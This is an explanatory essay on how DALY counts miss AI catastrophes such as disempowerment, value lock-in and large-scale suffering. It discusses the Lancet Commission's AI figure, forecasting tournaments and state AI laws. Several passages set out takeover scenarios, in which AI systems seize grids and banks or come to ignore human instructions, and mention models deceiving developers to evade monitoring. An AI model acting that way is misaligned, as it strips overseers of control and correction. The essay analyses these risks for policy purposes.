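# AI catastrophes that counts of deaths and DALYs cannot represent

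## How deaths and DALYs are counted, and four outcomes they miss

Public health researchers measure lost health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost through early death or illness. The unit lets researchers compare malaria with back pain, which a count of deaths does not allow because back pain kills almost nobody. The main user of the unit is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which has estimated the toll of diseases and injuries since the early 1990s. The GBD is an international project based at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle.

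In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* extended the method to the rest of the century. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reported from the launch that the Commission had identified 17 threats to health and expects each to cause at least one billion DALYs by 2100. COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million. The threats include obesity and the malicious use of artificial intelligence. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* gives a figure of about 10.4 billion DALYs for the malicious use of AI.

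Counts of deaths and DALYs rank threats by the harm they do to health. Some outcomes people fear from advanced AI are bad mainly for other reasons. Humanity might lose control of its own affairs but stay alive and well. One set of values might become permanent. Suffering might occur on an unprecedented scale, some of it in nonhuman beings. People who would otherwise have lived might never be born. All four outcomes barely count in DALYs because of how the unit works.

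### What goes into a DALY

The formula is a sum of two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost measure early death. The philosopher Tim Campbell gives the simple version of the calculation, which subtracts the age at death from the age a person could hope to reach in ideal conditions. *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions* (Campbell, 2025) explains that the 2015 edition of the GBD study set this reference age at 86.6 years, based on the lowest death rates in several populations. The same reference age applies everywhere, whatever the local life expectancy, so a death at 40 counts as 86.6 − 40 = 46.6 DALYs in both Chad and Japan, and a newborn's death counts as 86.6.

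Subtracting the age at death from life expectancy at birth is a simplification. In the 2023 edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) multiplies the number of deaths at each age by the standard life expectancy remaining at that age. Someone who has reached 40 has survived the dangers of childhood and can expect to live to a slightly older age than a newborn can, so the exact loss is slightly higher than subtraction gives.

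Years lived with disability measure illness and injury. Each condition has a disability weight, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead) that shows how much health a person loses per year with it. Campbell's example is tuberculosis, which in the 2010 edition had a weight of 0.331 in people without HIV, so ten years with it count as 10 × 0.331 = 3.31 DALYs. In people who also had HIV, the weight was 0.399, and ten years count as 3.99 DALYs. At a weight of 0.331, a year of tuberculosis counts the same as losing about four months of healthy life.

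Suppose ten million healthy people lose all political control overnight, but no one dies or falls ill. Years of life lost are zero because there are no deaths, and years lived with disability are zero because no one has acquired a condition with a disability weight. The total is 0 DALYs, and it would still be 0 for ten billion people. If the takeover drove some of them into depression, their depression would be counted like any other case, with nothing added for the cause.

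That zero is deliberate. For the first large set of weights, a panel of ten health experts scored 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* describes those early judgements as covering quality of life, social desirability and the value of an affected person's life, as well as health. Critics objected, and since the 2010 edition the researchers have asked the general public a narrower question. Respondents read descriptions of two people, each in thirty words or fewer of everyday language, and say which person is healthier.

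The 2010 round covered 220 health states. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* reports a sample of 14,710 people surveyed in five countries and another 16,328 online. These comparisons only rank the states, so the researchers also asked about the benefits of different life-saving and disease-prevention programmes, and used the answers to place each state on a scale from 0 to 1. More recent weights are based on answers from over 60,000 people.

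If a free citizen and a powerless subject are both in good health, the right answer to the same question is that neither is healthier. Even within medicine, asking only who is healthier has large effects. Infertility can be one of the great sorrows of a couple's life, yet Campbell cites a disability weight of only 0.011 for it. Someone who wants to measure only health may think this weight is right.

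### The world total and its use in setting priorities

The GBD collaborators estimate that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2.57 to 3.08 billion. That is about four months of healthy life for each person alive. Ischaemic heart disease accounts for 193 million and stroke for 157 million. The Lancet Commission's threshold for inclusion, one billion DALYs by 2100, is quite low, because diseases and injuries now cause that many in a little over four months.

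Totals like these are used to argue about how research money should be divided. On one common view, a disease that causes 10 per cent of all the suffering from disease should get 10 per cent of the health research budget, leaving aside how tractable each disease is. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, takes her statement of this principle from the philosopher Philip Kitcher and finds versions of it across the literature, often with DALYs as a proxy for suffering. One group of researchers she cites used it to criticise the World Health Organization for giving 87 per cent of its budget to infectious diseases that, by their figures, made up less than 15 per cent of the burden. In the 1990s, the US Congress ordered a review of how the National Institutes of Health (NIH) divides its funds. The review recommended taking account of the burden each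 disease imposes, according to *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*. The NIH also weighs scientific opportunity and the balance of its portfolio, and *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* reports that DALYs accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in its funding in 1999 and 33 per cent in 2006.

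Worldwide, the link looks weaker still. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, compared each disease group's share of 8.6 million research papers with its share of global DALYs. The mismatch halved between 1999 and 2019, mostly because the burden shifted towards diseases that scientists already studied, while research hardly shifted. When they held the research shares at their 1999 values and let only the burden change, the mismatch fell by almost as much. Burden-based rankings therefore seem to influence how people argue about priorities more than what gets done.

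Where people do allocate money in proportion to burden, the list of causes matters as much as the numbers. Wang objects that the GBD estimates assign burden to diseases and tend to leave out the social conditions behind them, which draws money towards biomedical research and away from public health. An outcome that is neither a disease nor an injury is counted as having no burden, so its proportional share of the budget is zero.

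For events that may never happen, forecasters also multiply the burden of the event by its probability to get the expected burden. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 billion DALYs, for example, has an expected burden of one billion DALYs. Campbell describes the Lancet Commission's yardstick in these terms. An unlikely catastrophe can then be compared with a common disease, but an outcome whose burden is counted as zero has an expected burden of zero even if it is certain to happen.

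### Four outcomes outside the sum

A burden forecast is a sum over every person alive in each year up to some end year. For each person, it adds the years of life lost if they die that year, or the disability weights of their conditions if they survive. An AI outcome can be left out of this sum at several points.

Disempowerment means that people lose effective influence over their economy, government and culture, whether or not anyone dies. In a hypothetical country, firms and ministries hand one decision after another to AI systems, because the systems decide faster and firms that hold out go bankrupt. Forty years later, people still vote, but nobody they elect can change what the systems do, and nobody can switch the systems off without stopping the food supply. Thanks to excellent medicine, people live longer and in less pain than their grandparents did, so the country's DALYs per head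 fall, which counts as a large improvement in public health.

DALYs exclude disempowerment because it is not on their list of health states. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* notes that the 2015 edition of the list used 235 states to represent all the non-fatal burden in the world. Lost freedom cannot be one of them as long as disability means a loss of health. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes a passage from the Lancet Commission's report on AI systems that come to seek "human disempowerment or elimination". Elimination would add an enormous number of DALYs, but disempowerment without illness would add none.

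Value lock-in occurs when one set of values, or one ruling order, becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it for a very long time. It can occur without disempowerment by machines, for instance when a human dictator uses obedient AI to stay in power. Suppose that in 2090 a ruling party gives AI systems control of the police, the courts and the schools, with instructions to preserve its doctrine, which denies medical care to a hereditary caste. The systems keep enforcing the doctrine, and every attempt at reform fails for a thousand years. The caste loses 50 million DALYs a year. A count that stops in 2100 includes ten years of this, or 500 million DALYs, which is half of what the Commission required to list a threat. The loss over the full thousand years is 50 billion DALYs, so the count misses 99 per cent of it.

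The end year determines which events are counted, but the years lost to those events can fall after it. A 20-year-old who dies in 2099 adds 66.6 DALYs to a count that ends in 2100, because the method assigns all the lost years to the date of death. The DALY itself doesn't set an end year. Forecasters choose one and could choose a later one, but extending the count to the year 3000 would mean guessing at the health of people then. A longer count would also miss a milder lock-in, in which the frozen doctrine is intolerant or merely stupid and everyone gets good medical care. That case scores zero in every year, as disempowerment does, because no health state describes it.

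Large-scale suffering is suffering far beyond anything in history, in humans, animals or artificial minds. Writers on the subject call the risk of it an s-risk. For example, a company could run a hundred billion artificial minds as workers and subject them to something that feels to them like severe pain because it makes them productive. Whether software could feel anything is an open question, but the GBD study estimates only the health of human populations, so it would leave out the artificial minds even if everyone agreed that they were in agony, just as it leaves out animals.

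DALYs count human suffering only up to a limit. No disability weight can exceed 1, so a year of one person's life can add at most one DALY. This holds even for someone with several conditions, because the GBD collaborators combine the weights by multiplication. In the usual form, two conditions with weights *a* and *b* have a combined weight of 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so two conditions of 0.5 each make 0.75. A prisoner kept alive in unbroken torment from the age of 40 until 86.6 therefore adds at most 46.6 DALYs, the same as the person who died at 40. Some people think that certain states are worse than being dead, but the scale cannot represent that judgement. The total for billions of suffering humans would still be very large, but it would understate the harm to them and leave out any harm to non-humans.

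Never-born people are those who would have lived if a catastrophe had not prevented their birth. If someone used AI to design a virus that caused no symptoms except permanent sterility, and it infected everybody before anyone noticed, everyone now alive would live out their natural lives, and the last of them would die about a century later. If a billion couples each tried for a child for twenty years, the weight of 0.011 for infertility would give 220 million DALYs for the sterility itself, or 440 million if the weight applied to each partner. Either figure is below the toll of COVID-19. Grief would add to the total, as would the hardship of the last old people, who would have no one younger to look after them, and these additions could be large. The people never born would add nothing, because years of life lost are counted from a death at some age, and someone who never existed has no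 age at death to subtract from 86.6.

After the last person dies, the yearly burden is zero, lower than any living population has ever had. While testing several moral justifications for the unit, Campbell remarks that it would be odd to count a loss for the unborn, since "the health losses from non-existence are not incurred by any individual". This is hard to fault as a point about health alone.

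### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means that no human beings are left. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been. Humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe even with everyone alive and healthy, for example through a permanent lock-in. News reports often use the two terms interchangeably. Common Dreams, for instance, writes of "existential risks" where the Commission writes of "extinction potential", a narrower idea.

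The size of a death toll does not determine whether an event is an extinction or an existential catastrophe. A sudden extinction that killed eight billion people, at an average of fifty lost years each, would cause 400 billion DALYs, over 140 times the world total for 2023. A war that killed half as many would cause 200 billion, but it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries and went on much as before. The sterility virus would be both, even though the infertility it caused would account for only a few hundred million DALYs.

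The two terms also require different kinds of evidence. Extinction is a matter of fact, but calling something an existential catastrophe requires judging what the future could have been and how much of its value has been lost. People who agree on the facts can disagree about that judgment, as they might in a case of permanent disempowerment. Someone who thinks a good future consists mainly of long, comfortable lives might see only a modest loss in the country with the superb medicine. Someone who thinks the future is worth much only if people direct their own affairs would say that most of its value had been lost.

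## The case for counting health loss only

Some people accept that a bloodless loss of political control scores 0 DALYs and still want the unit left as it is. They may value freedom, but they think that a measure of health should record health, that stretching it to cover other goods would spoil it for its original purpose, and that a catastrophe which leaves everyone healthy is a matter for voters and parliaments. Many of their reasons go back to Christopher Murray, the physician and economist who did most to design the DALY. Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and co-chairs the Lancet Commission, so he also had a leading part in the unit's most prominent application to AI.

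### Murray's reasons for the unit

Murray explained the DALY in 1994 in *Quantifying the Burden of Disease*, a paper for the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. He began with its purpose, which was to help governments set priorities for health services and research, identify the worst-off groups, and compare the results of different programmes. These tasks all require comparing unlike conditions. A ministry without a common unit still has to split one budget between them, and it will end up comparing them by instinct or by who lobbies hardest. A common unit makes the comparison public, so anyone who dislikes the result can point to the weight or death rate they dispute.

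The paper also says that similar health outcomes should count equally, so the only personal facts that may affect the number are age and sex. A death at 40 therefore counts the same in Chad as in Japan. Murray deliberately left out income and social status.

A better argument than tidiness for counting only health loss is that counting other losses would lower the measured value of saving the people who suffer them. Suppose DALYs included a disability weight of 0.1 for living without political freedom. Saving the life of a 40-year-old woman in a democracy would avert 46.6 DALYs, but saving her in a dictatorship would avert about 41.9, because 4.66 would be added for her remaining years without freedom. A health agency trying to avert the most DALYs would then have a reason to prefer patients in free countries, which people who care about freedom surely wouldn't want. Disability weights already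 cause this problem for people with chronic illnesses, and every new weight would spread it to more people.

Murray's first version of the DALY also measured more than health. It gave more weight to years lived in young adulthood than to years in infancy or old age, and it discounted the future at 3 per cent a year, so a healthy year lost 75 years from now counted for about a ninth of one lost today. The GBD researchers dropped both adjustments in the 2010 edition. Defenders can fairly describe the DALY's history as the gradual removal of everything but health.

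A second reason is to keep epidemiology separate from advocacy. Murray and the demographer Alan Lopez listed this among the aims of the GBD study in *Evidence-Based Health Policy*, published in *Science* in 1996. Campaigners for a particular disease have an incentive to pick the highest estimate of its toll, and if each campaign does so, their claims can add up to more deaths than occurred. The GBD study prevents this by assigning each death one underlying cause and requiring the deaths from all causes to add up to the number of people who died. Attributing another 100,000 deaths to malaria therefore means attributing 100,000 fewer to pneumonia or some other cause, whose specialists will object.

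No such check exists for a DALY-equivalent, a number of DALYs assigned by judgement to a loss other than health. At a weight of 0.01, a little below the weight for infertility, eight billion people living without political control for 75 years would add 6 billion DALYs. At 0.05 they would add 30 billion, nearly three times the Commission's figure for malicious AI. Both weights sound modest and neither could be checked against death registers, so whoever chose the weight would largely determine the ranking.

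Disability weights are also judgements, but people agree on them to a surprising extent. *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes* (Salomon et al., 2012), which reports the surveys used for the 2010 weights, found that the answers from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The other countries were Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States. Similar agreement seems unlikely on how bad a year without political control is for a healthy person, though a survey could test that.

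The last reason to count only health loss is that the estimates stay close to the evidence. *Five insights from the Global Burden of Disease Study 2019* (GBD 2019 Viewpoint Collaborators, 2020) describes the project as a "rules-based synthesis of the available evidence". If the same procedure turns data into estimates in all 204 countries and territories, a government cannot get a better result by asking for a more favourable method. Of the three reasons, this one is the most vulnerable to challenge when the subject changes from diseases to events that have never happened.

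### How the Lancet Commission chose its threats

IHME (2022) announced the Commission in December of that year. It named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and antimicrobial resistance as subjects, along with any other threats that might emerge, but did not name AI. The Commission's other co-chair is Natalia Kanem, then head of the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA). While the work was under way, UNFPA included AI in a list of candidate themes.

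The Commission examined hundreds of candidate threats, according to NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*. To be included, a threat had to reach one billion DALYs and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*, there had to be measures that could reduce it. Judgement also played a part. In an interview summarised in CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, Murray mentioned that the Commission had left out meteors, and also mirror life, which he thought it was too early to include. Mirror life means hypothetical microbes, built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, that immune systems might fail to recognise. The same summary calls malicious AI a wildcard that has to be taken into account.

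Nine of the 17 threats on the final list are diseases, conditions or habits: obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, high alcohol consumption, poor mental health, unhealthy ageing, childhood malnutrition, antimicrobial resistance and naturally occurring pandemics. Three are social or economic: low educational attainment, income inequality and declining international aid for health. Two are environmental: air pollution and climate change. The other three are conventional conflict, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI.

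Wang's complaint that burden estimates overlook the conditions behind disease has much less force against a list of threats that includes social ones such as inequality and schooling. A social or political cause can enter a count of DALYs as long as ill health follows from it, without a disability weight for poverty itself. A defender of counting only health loss can say the same about AI. If disempowered people go hungry or lose their doctors, the count will rise. If their health never suffers, the defender will ask what makes this a catastrophe. Part of the answer depends on how often loss of control would lead to deaths.

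### What the figure of 10.4 billion means

The Commission's figure for the malicious use of AI is 10.4 billion DALYs. For nuclear conflict it is 9.35 billion, with 133 million deaths. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the programme note for the Berlin presentation, defines the DALY figures as "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs from 2025 to 2100, which is the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat. News reports have usually described such numbers more broadly, as the years of health the world will or could lose to each threat.

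Climate change shows how the subtraction works. Asianet Newsable reports that holding warming to about 1.8°C rather than 4.4°C would prevent the loss of about 1.89 billion healthy years. Warming of 1.8°C also does plenty of harm, but that harm occurs in both scenarios, so it cancels out. "Amenable" therefore means avertable, and Murray likewise told NDTV that the estimates highlight how much health loss could be avoided in each area.

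The 10.4 billion DALYs are the difference in expected burden between the worst plausible path and the best. The word "expected" indicates that the figure is weighted by probability and is not the toll of an AI catastrophe. Its size also suggests this, because a sudden extinction would cause the loss of about 400 billion DALYs, and 10.4 billion is only 2.6 per cent of that. If the best plausible path still leaves some chance of catastrophe, the full expected burden on the worst path is higher than 10.4 billion, because the figure leaves out the burden expected on the best path.

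The nuclear figures look like averages over probabilities as well. Common Dreams quotes the Commission's warning that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region of the world. A famine on that scale could kill billions, so 133 million deaths makes more sense as a large toll multiplied by a small chance. The 9.35 billion DALYs come to about 70 per death, well above the fifty or so years that an average person alive today has left. Presumably either many of the dead would be children, or some of the total comes from illness and hunger among the survivors.

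Comparability looks both most useful and most strained when CNN notes that the AI figure is about the same as those for obesity and naturally occurring pandemics. This comparison requires a common unit, and a health minister might reasonably find it useful. But the obesity figure extends an observed trend. The number of overweight people is rising in every country, and estimates suggest that 60 per cent of adults could be overweight or obese by 2050. AI has no such trend to extend because, in the words of the report, "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has occurred. Equal figures can represent both a near-certain loss spread over billions of lives and a small chance of everyone dying.

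The accounting that limits advocates' claims in the GBD study doesn't carry over to the Commission's estimates either. The GBD study assigns each death in 2023 one underlying cause, but the Commission's threats overlap. Obesity raises blood pressure, and both are on the list. According to Common Dreams, the report lists autonomous nuclear weapons as a possible misuse of AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI as a possible cause of nuclear conflict. Adding up the 17 figures would therefore count some deaths twice. The estimates also don't have to match a recorded total, because no register of deaths exists for 2090, so a forecaster can double the AI figure without lowering any other.

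### The forecasts behind the AI risk

The Commission cites AI forecasts from superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and from AI experts. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity at 2.1 per cent, and the experts put it at 12 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures are 0.4 per cent and 3 per cent.

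These forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Apart from rounding, they match the original study, *Forecasting Existential Risks* by Karger and colleagues (2023), which gives median probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2100 of 2.13 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among AI experts. For extinction, the medians are 0.38 and 3 per cent. The 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters, first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised them. The two groups' forecasts converged little over months of debate.

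The study defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. That was about 800 million deaths at the 2022 world population. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the people then alive, so it would not have qualified. The study defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Both definitions use head counts so that forecasters would know what they were forecasting. The five-year window excludes slow catastrophes.

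On extinction alone, the superforecasters' probability would imply an expected burden of about 1.6 billion DALYs, and the experts' about 12 billion. CNN reports that the Commission itself found "wide divergence" among the forecasters it worked with. A published figure of 10.4 billion looks accurate to within a few per cent, but it could change several-fold depending on whose forecasts are used.

The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and its participants badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error is little direct evidence about the chance of extinction, since a system can be good at mathematics without being dangerous, but it is a reason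 to treat the lower extinction estimates with some caution.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a different pattern for major harm driven by AI, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. The median superforecaster gave such harm a 70 per cent chance by 2050, and the median expert gave it 62 per cent. The two groups are therefore close on harms with some precedent, and the superforecasters are, if anything, more worried. Both groups also thought a global AI catastrophe was roughly five times as likely if AI capabilities advance rapidly as if they advance slowly. An estimate of the expected burden from AI therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI research will advance, and epidemiologists have no data on that for the 2060s.

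None of this gives defenders of health-only counting much reason to include other harms. If the AI figure is already uncertain by a factor of seven when it covers only health, adding a guess about the value of freedom would hardly improve it. But the uncertainty does weaken the claim that health-only counting stays close to what can be measured, because although health loss is measurable, nobody has measured the AI events that would cause it.

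### Disempowerment as a pathway

The Commission's "malicious use" category also includes a danger that requires no malicious person. Common Dreams lists several ways in which, according to the report, people could use AI to do harm, including designing bioweapons and launching ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. The last pathway is the loss of control over an artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, which acts on its own and does not share human aims. The report's warning about "human disempowerment or elimination" refers to this pathway, and the danger is greater if such a system gains access to financial networks or key infrastructure.

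Suppose AI systems take control of the power grid and the banks in 2050. In one version, they cut off the food supply and four billion people die, a loss of 200 billion DALYs. In the other, they keep everyone fed and medicated but ignore human instructions from then on. This second version adds only the illness the takeover causes, perhaps a wave of anxiety and depression. The Commission's report describes both as possible endings of a single pathway, but its unit can record only the first.

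An estimate that relied on the tournament's forecasts would leave out the second ending. Nobody dies in it, so the forecasters had no reason to include it in their probabilities. Even if they had, the estimate would multiply that probability by a burden close to zero. Using different forecasters would not help, because the question itself would have to change.

A defender can answer that the omission is harmless if readers know about it. The Commission's title refers to threats to health. Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* notes that the assessment examines the consequences of an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war, and how far preventive action could reduce the risks, without predicting either event. CNN cites an editorial in *The Lancet* saying the goal is to "catalyse" action at every level of government, not to rank threats. Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist on the Commission,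 told Asianet Newsable that the aim was to show policymakers where interventions could bring meaningful benefits.

The disclaimer is useful, but if 17 threats each have a figure in the same unit, readers will still rank them, because a common unit exists for that purpose. The World Health Summit gave its session on the findings the subtitle "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action in a World of Diverse Threats". Stoppel (2026), in *Die größten Gefahren für die Menschheit* ("The greatest dangers to humanity"), told German readers that AI and nuclear war could in theory wipe out humanity but that the Commission regards quite different threats as even more consequential. This ranks the threats as dangers to humanity rather than to health. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, put the "extinction potential" of two threats in the headline instead.

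Both journalists had grounds for their emphasis, because the Commission sorts threats in two ways. It gives DALY figures, and it also presents what the World Health Summit calls a pyramid of threats. One level is for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, another is for major catastrophic threats above one billion DALYs, and another is for the wider range of causes that shape health. Nuclear conflict and AI are on the extinction level and obesity is not, though its DALY figure is about as large. The commissioners evidently thought extinction deserved its own level regardless of expected DALYs. This is a sensible addition, and it makes a strict health-only position harder to hold, since the DALY count alone would not have singled out those two threats. Permanent disempowerment in good health has no level in the pyramid, because it is not extinction and would not reach a billion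 DALYs.

### Thresholds of death and damage in AI law

Lawmakers have also defined AI catastrophes by counting casualties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

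The incident must also involve a model doing one of the things listed in the act: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Like the Commission, California's legislature recognised loss of control as a route to catastrophe but did not count it as a catastrophe in itself. A model that escaped its developer and took over a ministry's decisions without hurting anyone or damaging anything would not meet the definition. The country that drifts into dependence on AI over forty years would not meet it either, because the drift is not a single incident.

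The act's rules on reporting incidents follow the same approach, with one exception. Developers must report a loss of control to the state if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This second requirement applies even if nobody is hurt, although the risk must still be one of deaths, injuries or damage.

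New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of that text with definitions close to California's, so the two states will measure catastrophe in much the same way.

Legislators have good reasons for thresholds like these. Developers need to know in advance what the law covers, and a court can establish that 51 people died or that repairs cost $1 billion far more easily than it can decide whether a society still governs itself. The property threshold also lets the laws cover harms that DALYs miss, such as a cyberattack that empties a million bank accounts without affecting their owners' health.

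Still, the arguments for keeping the DALY narrow apply only partly to legal thresholds. A threshold determines who has duties, and covering both 51 deaths and the end of humanity does not imply that they are equally bad. Legislators could add the loss of control over a power grid or an army to the list of triggers without deciding how many deaths it is equivalent to, though defining it clearly enough for a court might be difficult.

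## The case for adding the life-years of future people

Some writers accept the life-year as a measure and object only that the count excludes future people. After an extinction, they would count ten billion lost life-years for every year in which ten billion people would have been alive. They can do this without assigning a value to freedom or defining a new health state, but they must assume that a missing year of healthy life is a loss even if the person who would have lived it is never born. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person can lose anything.

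The DALY's history gives a little support to counting future people's life-years. Under Murray's original 3 per cent discount, ten billion people living forever added up to only about 330 billion life-years. DALYs no longer carry this discount, so a year of health in the year 5000 counts as much as one today, provided the calculation includes it.

### Sixteen quadrillion life-years

A calculation about biosecurity, the protection of people against outbreaks and biological attacks, shows how counting the life-years of future people works. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) compares two benefits of biosecurity spending, which can prevent deaths in small attacks and slightly lower the chance of human extinction.

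To estimate the life-years lost to extinction, they assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁶, or 16 quadrillion, life-years. They could have assumed a far longer period, since the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

A sudden extinction would cause a loss of about 400 billion DALYs if only living people count. Adding future people multiplies that loss by 40,000, to 16 quadrillion. The count for the sterility virus would rise from a few hundred million DALYs to nearly the same total. Obesity will not end the species, so its count would stay at about ten billion, less than the expected loss from a threat with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction.

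Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no past human extinctions to calculate a probability from, so they estimated it in three ways and called the results rough guesses. They took one range from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05 per cent from a natural pandemic and 2 per cent from an engineered one.

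Millett and Snyder-Beattie based another estimate on laboratory accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent that American research on enhanced pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of such research. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting chance of existential catastrophe per century is between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500.

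The remaining method extrapolates from past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, the factor is about three. If the pattern holds for even the largest attacks, about one attack in 70,000 kills more than five billion people. With one attack a year, and a 10 per cent chance that a disaster of that size leads to human extinction, the risk of extinction is about 0.014 per cent per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.005 per cent. Both estimates extend the curve very far beyond the events it was fitted to.

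The highest of these estimates is 12,500 times the lowest, but the multiplier is so large that Millett and Snyder-Beattie reach the same ranking with any of them.

### What a life-year costs

Their programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that it would cost $250 billion over a century. They assumed that the programme would cut deaths from ordinary attacks by 20 per cent but the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent, because whoever designed a disease to kill everyone would probably design it to defeat medicine too. Nobody has measured either effect. Both effects stay fixed in the comparisons below, so that only the way of counting changes.

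The cost of saving a life-year is then

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the programme, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. For extinction they rounded L down to 10¹⁶. With the survey's 2 per cent, the result is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year. The lowest laboratory estimate gives about $1,600.

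By comparison, the same programme is far less cost-effective against ordinary biological threats. If one biological disaster a century kills 100,000 people, each of whom loses 50 years of life, the programme saves a million life-years at $250,000 each. For attacks that kill no more than ten people, the cost is at least $25 million per life-year.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also repeated the calculation for policymakers who care mostly about people alive now and in the near future. With a 5 per cent discount rate, saving a life-year costs $1,300 to $52,000 on the survey's estimates, $190,000 to $500,000 on the power law, and $330,000 to $16 million on the laboratory estimates. Rich countries generally consider it reasonable to pay less than $100,000 for a year of healthy life. Only the survey's figures fall below that, so the claim that preventing extinction is worth the money even for the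 near term depends on an informal poll of conference-goers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that basic health care is better value on the other estimates.

### One scale for malaria nets, chickens and extinction

In 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities released a calculator that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and extinction prevention. It gives every result in DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000. The team preferred this to dollars per DALY because a project to prevent extinction changes nothing in most simulated futures, which makes its cost per DALY infinite in those futures.

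For global health, the team took existing estimates, such as those of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and put a range around each. For animals, it started with how many a project reaches and how much their welfare improves, then scaled the result down by the probability that the species is sentient and by its capacity for welfare. For extinction, it counted extra years of human life lived.

Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations. The project prevents an extinction in a few of them and causes one in a few others. If the user allows for a long future, the average switches between positive and negative from run to run and settles only after billions of draws.

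By default, the count stops after a thousand years, and the population is limited to what the Earth can support. Users can extend the count until people have spread across the galaxy, and then the result depends almost entirely on how soon humanity dies out and how fast it expands. In the online discussion of the release, one reader called a thousand years far too short, and another thought the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The Rethink Priorities team replied that users should put very little trust in the settings, which its members had struggled to agree on.

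Most of the advantage of preventing extinction comes from life-years in the distant future. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, described a comparison by her colleague Laura Duffy that counted no more than 180 years ahead and assumed a population of about today's size. Projects that lowered the risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars were about as cost-effective as malaria nets. Even under very favourable assumptions, such projects were only about a hundred times better.

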